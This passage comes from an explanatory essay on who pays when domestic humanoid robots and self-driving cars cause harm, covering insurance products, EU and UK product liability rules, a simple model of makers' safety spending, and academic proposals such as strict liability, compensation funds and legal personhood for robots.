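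In another dispute, a customer in Hunan rented a humanoid robot without an operator in October 2025, and the owner, a Mr Zeng, later found that an arm joint was sticking. He kept part of the deposit for the repair, and the customer sued, saying that the joint had stuck from the start. Mr Zeng returned the full deposit because his evidence was incomplete and proving his case would have taken too long. A family accused of damaging a subscription robot could be in the same position as the customer, but the robot company would have the logs.

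Chinese insurers have entered this market quickly. CPIC introduced the first insurance product for commercial humanoid robots in September 2025, according to the Russian news agency Prime. In January 2026, Ping An sold a policy that combines insurance with a rental contract and covers third-party injuries, product quality and data leaks, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. The state-owned insurer PICC made China's first payout for a commercial humanoid on 17 April 2026, paying the Shanghai rental platform Qingtianzu 5,976.87 yuan (less than $1,000) after one of its robots toppled over in use.

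The sum looks like a repair bill, so the first payout seems to have gone to the robot's owner and not to an injured person. Qingtianzu probably received it because the platform requires every robot on it to be insured, as its chief executive, Li Yiyan, had told cnyes. Most of the rental firms that Legal Daily interviewed did not know how to insure a robot. Requiring insurance, even through a private rule, evidently gets more robots insured than just making a policy available.

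PYMNTS reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido also planned to sell robot insurance from November 2026, at premiums about 20 per cent above those for conventional industrial equipment. The policy covers repairs, third-party claims and replacement workers, so it is meant for businesses. It excludes damage from cyber attacks, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 in *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*. A similar exclusion in a family's policy for a humanoid could leave them without cover if someone deliberately took control of the robot.

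### Broken lamps, bankrupt makers and injured children

Small losses remain the easiest to ignore. If a humanoid breaks its owner's £200 lamp in Britain, the owner cannot claim from the maker under the 1987 Act, which excludes property damage of £275 or less. The European Union has abolished its similar €500 threshold, so an owner in Germany can claim for the lamp, but the claim is hardly worth making if a lawyer's letter costs more than the lamp. Insurance may not help either, because the owner usually has to pay the first part of any loss.

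If 10,000 robots each break €100 worth of belongings a year, families lose €1 million in total, but no single owner has a reason to sue and the maker has little financial reason to improve the robots' grip. Collective lawsuits could change this, since all EU states now have procedures for consumers to claim together, though the families would still have to find one another. A subscriber who pays $499 a month can put some pressure on the maker by cancelling, but a buyer who has already paid $20,000 can only complain.

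A bankrupt maker is a rarer but much worse problem. The directive allows but does not require states to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, when no liable company is left. Germany's parliament asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the representatives of foreign makers and a privately financed compensation fund, according to A&O Shearman, but the request is not binding. Many humanoid companies are young and lose money, so the visitor may be unable to collect from the maker if its investors stop funding it.

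When an owner modifies a robot, someone it injures may be able to sue only the owner, and only for negligence. If a hobbyist installs free walking software on a cheap humanoid and it falls on a neighbour, the volunteers who wrote the software owe nothing under the directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The robot's maker can argue that it never controlled the software. The hobbyist counts as a manufacturer only if he puts the modified robot on the market or into commercial use. A negligence claim against him is plausible if he skipped the testing, but his insurer may object to paying for harm caused by a robot he rebuilt himself.

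The new rules protect injured families better than insurance does. The directive covers anyone injured by a defective product, including the owner and the owner's children. Household liability policies commonly exclude injuries to members of the household, and the new British policy covers visitors and other third parties. If a parent's careless order to a robot injured a child and the robot had no defect, the child could claim only against that parent, and no insurer would cover the claim.

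Under the directive, a parent's carelessness does not reduce what the maker of a defective robot owes an injured child. Suppose a robot with a faulty grip spills hot soup on a child, the damages are €40,000, and a court puts 30 per cent of the fault on the father, who told the robot to carry the pan past her. The maker must pay the child the full €40,000, but national law may let it recover €12,000 from the father, leaving the household with €28,000. If the soup had scalded the father instead, the court could have reduced his compensation because he was partly at fault.

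Those rights depend on the family making a claim. A guest with a broken wrist has a reason to find out whether the robot's software failed, but the father may conclude that he should have carried the soup himself. The maker would then never learn that its robot had a faulty grip.

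## Comparing the proposals by cost, safety and trust

A maker that never hears about the injuries its robots cause doesn't pay for them, so it saves no money by preventing them. A simple economic model predicts how much a maker will spend on safety when it bears all, some or none of the cost of accidents. The model helps to compare the legal proposals, although the figures below are illustrative.

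### How the maker's share of the cost affects safety

Suppose a maker spends *x* pounds on the safety of each robot. Over the robot's life, the chance of an accident is 1/(10 + *x*), and an accident does £10,000 of harm. The maker bears a share *s* of that harm, from 0 if it never pays to 1 if it always pays in full. Its expected cost per robot is:

*x* + *s* × 10,000/(10 + *x*)

The maker gains by spending more on safety as long as each extra pound saves it more than a pound in claims. It stops when *s* × 10,000/(10 + *x*)² = 1, which gives *x* = 100√*s* − 10. If *x* is negative, the maker spends nothing.

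| Maker's share of the harm | Safety spending per robot | Chance of an accident | Expected harm per robot | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90 | 1% | £100 | £190 |
| 0.25 | £40 | 2% | £200 | £240 |
| 0 | £0 | 10% | £1,000 | £1,000 |

The last column shows the total cost to society. It is lowest when the maker bears the full cost of the harm, because the maker's cost then equals society's. Spending more than £90 would prevent more accidents, but each would cost more than £10,000 to prevent. A limit of £10,000 per accident prevented is easier to accept for a broken wrist than for a child's death.

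Raising the maker's share of the cost of harm from nothing to a quarter saves £760 per robot, while raising it from a quarter to the whole saves only another £50. Few real makers bear none of the cost, because they also lose customers after a well-publicised accident. But a maker that is fully liable in law still bears only a quarter of the cost if three out of four injured families never claim.

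### When the user can also prevent accidents

Suppose the owner can halve the risk by clearing the floor and keeping guests away from the robot, which takes effort worth £20. If the maker pays for every accident regardless, the owner saves no money by doing this. If the owner did so anyway, the maker's best spending would fall to about £61, the risk to 0.7 per cent, and the total cost, including the owner's effort, from £190 to about £151.

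*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule that gives both operators and victims a reason to be careful. An operator whose carelessness causes an accident pays for it, and careless victims bear their own losses. If both were careful, the maker pays, whether or not the robot was defective. In the example, a careless owner would save £20 of effort but face a 1.4 per cent chance of a £10,000 bill, an expected cost of about £141. The owner would therefore take care, and the maker would pay for the accidents that still happened.

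Guerra and colleagues treat safety research as a lasting investment, since nobody has to develop the same safer algorithm twice. In their model, the expected harm is (*wz*/*r*)*pL*, where *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how active potential victims are around it, *p* is the risk given how careful people are, *L* is the loss from an accident and *r* is the maker's spending on research. The best level of spending is *r* = √(*wzpL*), so if operators use a robot four times as much, it is worth spending twice as much on research.

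Under this rule, careful owners pay nothing for the accidents that remain, so they have no financial reason to use the robot less. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers could charge for each hour or mile, since robots can record their use. Safer robots would have lower fees, so buyers would have a reason to prefer them even if they couldn't judge the software.

The rule depends on courts telling careful users from careless ones, which is hard in a home, where most families sometimes leave a toy on the floor. If courts blamed the family in three accidents out of four, the maker would bear only a quarter of the harm, and under the first model it would spend £40 instead of £90. The maker would also have a reason to collect evidence against its customers. Guerra and colleagues consider this an advantage because it encourages care, but the maker might present records of the toy on the floor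 and leave out those of the robot's slow reaction. The rule therefore needs to give users the right to see the same records.

The rule also assumes an operator with at least some control, so it is of little use for a passenger in a driverless taxi. It treats the maker as a single company and does not settle how a carmaker and a software developer should divide the cost.

### Makers too poor to pay

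If a maker can pay only £2,500 towards each £10,000 injury, it bears a quarter of the cost no matter how strict the law is. It will spend £40 on safety, and each victim will lose £7,500.

A start-up close to bankruptcy may have even less reason to be careful. Suppose it has sold 10,000 robots and its owners would lose £500,000, or £50 per robot, if it failed. Making the robots properly safe and paying all the claims would cost £190 per robot. Spending nothing on safety and going bankrupt when the claims arrive would cost the owners only £50. Few founders would make this calculation, but a company short of cash can reach the same result by postponing tests.

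Insurance can restore the incentive if the law requires makers to have it before they sell a robot. An insurer that can judge the robot's safety would charge £1,000 if the maker spent nothing on safety and £100 if it spent £90, so the maker would again face the whole cost. But if the insurer charged every maker the same premium, no maker would save money by improving its robot. Insurers have little accident data on home humanoids, so early premiums may vary little between makers, although an insurer can still refuse to cover a company with no test results.

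Guerra and colleagues point out that the threat of a lawsuit no longer deters a maker that has gone out of business, though its old robots may stay in use. They suggest periodic inspections, with the power to withdraw approval from dangerous machines. Leasing would also help while the company survives, because it could replace an old robot when the lease was renewed. A family that had paid $20,000 for its robot would be less willing to hand it back.

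### Strict liability, insurance and funds

The table compares the main proposals. Under strict liability as defined here, unlike under product liability, the victim does not have to prove a defect.

| Proposal | Who pays the victim | Who has a reason to prevent harm | Who explains the accident | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the maker | The maker, if it has the money | The maker | The maker, unless it pays without explaining | Higher prices and less careful users |
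| Strict liability for the operator | The robotaxi firm or the family | The operator, who may be unable to change the software | The operator, who may not have the records | Insurance for every operator |
| Compulsory insurance with recourse | The insurer | The maker, if insurers regularly recover from it | Insurer and maker, perhaps only to each other | Premiums and disputes between companies |
| Compensation fund | The fund | Hardly anyone, if the levy is flat | Nobody, unless the fund investigates | A levy on each machine, and staff |
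| Legal personality for the robot | The robot's own account or insurance | Whoever has to fill the account | Nobody new | Registration and an account for each robot |

Strict liability for the operator suits robotaxis better than household robots. A firm that buys thousands of cars can demand safer software or make the developer share the cost of crashes. A family with one humanoid can do neither. Guerra and colleagues argue more generally that makers can pass the cost of liability on to users through prices, whereas users cannot easily pass it back. This is a strong reason to hold the maker liable first when a domestic robot causes harm. The visitor in Leeds whose wrist was broken by the falling robot would then have to prove only that it fell on its own and injured her.

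Compulsory insurance with recourse, the principle behind the British rule for listed self-driving cars, pays victims reliably, but its effect on safety depends on whether insurers then recover the money from the maker. If they do so in only one case in four, the maker bears a quarter of the cost of the harm. Standing agreements between insurers and makers could raise that share at little cost, especially if they set the payments by each model's accident rate.

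A fund protects victims even when the maker is bankrupt or unknown, but it can weaken makers' incentive to prevent harm. Suppose ten makers of equal size split the cost of all claims equally. Each pays only a tenth of the cost of the harm its own robots do, so it spends about £22 per robot on safety and the risk rises to 3.2 per cent. The total cost is then about £338 per robot, compared with £190 when each maker pays for its own accidents. A levy based on each maker's accident record would restore much of the incentive.

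The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed replacing lawsuits over automated-vehicle injuries with a fund financed by manufacturers. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, they compare the fund with workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without requiring proof of fault. They admit that workers' compensation has flaws but see no significant desire to return to lawsuits. The comparison is less reassuring about whether victims would learn what caused their injuries, because a worker usually knows which machine injured her and how, while a pedestrian may not know why a car failed to detect her.

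Any of these proposals could reassure someone who fears bearing a loss alone. A fund may do less for trust in the strict sense, because it pays without anyone accepting that they owed the victim something better. Strict liability gives the victim a company to trust or distrust, but the company may prefer to pay quickly and say nothing. A duty to disclose the machine's records would improve every proposal in the table, and it would probably cost less than arguing over fault in court. It therefore makes sense to combine the proposals so that the maker pays first, insurance guarantees the money, a fund covers the remaining cases, and the victim receives the records in every case.

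### Making the robot itself liable

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for harm caused by robots. It also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that the law could not treat a robot like a company, because people represent and direct a company. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. In 2020 the European Parliament dropped the idea and recommended strict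 liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance.

Suppose the law shields the maker by limiting claims to the robot's own account. In the model, if the maker has to put £2,500 into the account and loses it only after an accident, it bears a quarter of the harm and spends £40 on safety. If the buyer fills the account, the maker bears none of the harm and spends nothing on safety. Putting enough money in the account to pay every claim would remove this problem, but compulsory insurance does the same without making the robot a legal person.

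Leibo and colleagues make a better case for legal personality, though for a different kind of machine. They treat personality as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so a machine could be sued without having the right to vote. Their example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it does harm, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell if the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. A court could seize the agent's money or its core software in the same way.

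The comparison with ships works less well for domestic robots. A ship may be worth more than the claim against it, and seizing it gives its owner a reason to appear in court. A second-hand humanoid might sell for a few thousand pounds, far less than the cost of a serious injury, and if a court sold it, the loss would fall on the family rather than the maker. Nearly every domestic robot also has an owner and a maker whom the victim can identify, so legal personality doesn't help the visitor with the broken wrist, though it could become useful for machines that nobody owns.

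### Paying damages to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, the law professor Shavell (2019) argues that strict liability will do little to make roads safer once most cars drive themselves. He imagines a collision between two such cars in which each owner loses $25,000. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each still bears only $25,000 of the $50,000 cost to society, the same as with no liability. Making the manufacturers liable instead gives the same result in his model, because they recover the expected payments through per-mile fees.

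Shavell proposes making each side pay its damages to the state. A then bears his own $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000, so he faces the full $50,000, as does B. This can lead people to buy safer cars. In one of his examples, A can buy a car for $30,000 and expect accident losses of his own of $3,750 over 10,000 miles, or spend $31,000 on a safer car and expect losses of $3,125. If A counts only his own losses, the cheaper car costs him $33,750 and the safer one $34,125, so he buys the cheaper car. If he has to count both sides' losses, the totals become $37,500 and $37,250, and he buys the safer car.

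Under Shavell's proposal, victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which he considers a cheaper way to compensate people than lawsuits. He concedes that both sides would gain by hiding an accident, but expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue, so they prefer to pay careful victims directly.

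Shavell's proposal to have damages paid to the state fits collisions between cars much better than the accidents that worry pedestrians and families. When a robotaxi breaks a pedestrian's leg, its owner suffers little harm, so ordinary strict liability already makes the company bear nearly the whole cost. Shavell expects it to work tolerably well when one side causes the harm and the other suffers it. A family could also hide an accident at home far more easily than car owners could hide a collision. Paying the state would do little for trust either, since the government would collect the money for the pedestrian's broken leg.

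His argument about strict liability also assumes that buyers can judge how safe a car is and will pay for safety that protects them. If they can't tell which of two driving systems is safer, a maker that isn't liable has little reason to offer the safer one, so liability matters more than in his model.

### Makers that accept liability by choice

Some carmakers have promised to pay without waiting for a law. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo has yet to sell the public a car with that mode, so it has not had to keep the promise.

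Mercedes-Benz went further and sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022 and later in the United States. Motoring magazines reported that the company would take legal responsibility while the system was driving. At Level 3, responsibility passes from the driver to the technology, as auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* explains. According to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, Drive Pilot worked in the United States only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour, and cost $2,500 a year.

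Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class this year because of lukewarm demand and high production costs. Its replacement, a Level 2 system, works in far more places but leaves the driver responsible. Auto.cz says the company is still developing a new Level 3 system, with no date set, while Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 and move to Level 4, which it doesn't expect in its production cars until after 2030. Customers evidently did not value a transfer of responsibility enough to pay for a system they could rarely use.

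The Chinese carmaker BYD has made the most unusual promise, because it covers driver assistance. On 28 May 2026 it offered to pay for accidents involving the city-driving function of God's Eye, its Level 2 system. The main terms are:

- The cover lasts one year and applies only in China.
- It applies to new buyers and to existing owners who upgrade to God's Eye 5.0.
- The user must be legally liable for the accident and must have followed the system's rules.
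- BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries, without an upper limit.

A claim doesn't raise the owner's commercial insurance premium the following year (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The word "urban" in the offer suggests it excludes motorways, according to electrive's *BYD introduces damage cover for driver assistance system in China* (2026).

The third condition matters most. A driver who crashes while looking at a phone has presumably broken the rules. George McGee, who was speeding and reaching for his phone when his Tesla crashed in Key Largo, would probably have received nothing under such an offer. The offer helps drivers who were watching but couldn't react in time. They are the most at risk of unfair blame, so the offer is valuable even with the condition. But BYD may hold the data that shows whether a driver was watching, and it has a financial interest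 in finding that the driver wasn't.

BYD made a similar promise for automatic parking in July 2025. Infostart's *Először fordul elő, hogy egy autógyár kártérítést fizet az önvezető módban történt* (2026) reports the company's claim that use of the parking function then rose from 21 to 93 per cent. This is the most direct evidence from real behaviour that a promise to pay makes people more willing to use a machine. However, the figure is BYD's own and has no comparison group, and advertising or better software may explain part of the rise. Drivers who worry mainly about scratched bumpers may just be glad that someone else will pay for the repairs. The rise therefore shows greater acceptance, and perhaps a belief that BYD would not make the offer unless the system worked.

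A company can let a voluntary promise expire, and the makers least likely to offer one are those with dangerous machines or weak finances. Pedestrians also have no say in whether the car that hits them comes from a company that made the promise.

### Would heavier liability delay safer machines?

Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, fear that liability could keep self-driving cars off the road even though they would make it safer. A self-driving car can detect more than a person, so a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. If self-driving cars cut 100 crashes to 20, and carmakers went from paying for two of the 100 to paying for all 20, their bill would rise tenfold even though the roads were much safer. Marchant and Bazzi also expect juries to be harsh towards unfamiliar technology and to award punitive damages more often.

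Marchant and Bazzi describe a 2017 crash in San Francisco in which a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving car from Cruise. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors still settled his lawsuit on undisclosed terms, and his lawyer said he was satisfied. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that anyone would have sued over an ordinary car. Their other main example is less convincing. They write that a human driver would probably also have killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but the safety board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

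The model supports their worry about excessive damages. If courts made a maker pay four times the harm, it would spend £190 per robot on safety and the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent. But the total cost would be £240, the same as when the maker paid only a quarter of the harm. Some buyers might keep an older and more dangerous machine because the new one cost too much.

Ordinary strict liability can also discourage a safer machine if human drivers are liable only when careless. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers injure 100 people, self-driving cars injure 70, and each injury costs £10,000. If the human drivers were careless in 60 cases, they pay £600,000. The maker of the self-driving cars pays £700,000 for all 70 injuries. The maker pays £100,000 more than the human drivers, although its cars do £300,000 less harm.

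The best reply is to apply the same liability rule to human-driven and self-driving cars. If human drivers or their insurers also paid for every injury, they would pay £1 million and the safer car would have the advantage. German law comes close by making the keeper of any car strictly liable. Lowering liability for machines would also remove the distortion, but it would leave more victims without compensation and give makers less reason to reduce the 70 injuries.

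Little evidence so far suggests that liability has held robotaxis back. Waymo has grown quickly in the United States, where juries can award large sums. Mercedes attributed its retreat from Level 3 to demand and cost, although passionandcar.fr's *Mercedes jette l'éponge sur la conduite autonome avancée* (2026) lists unclear legal responsibility among the obstacles to such systems. Smaller companies that couldn't get insurance may have given up earlier without being counted.

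In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help victims with negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. The new product liability rules still help people injured by a defective robot, but an injured person who accuses a robot's operator of carelessness has to rely on national law.

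US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle whether driving software counts as one, and let victims sue developers under federal law. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
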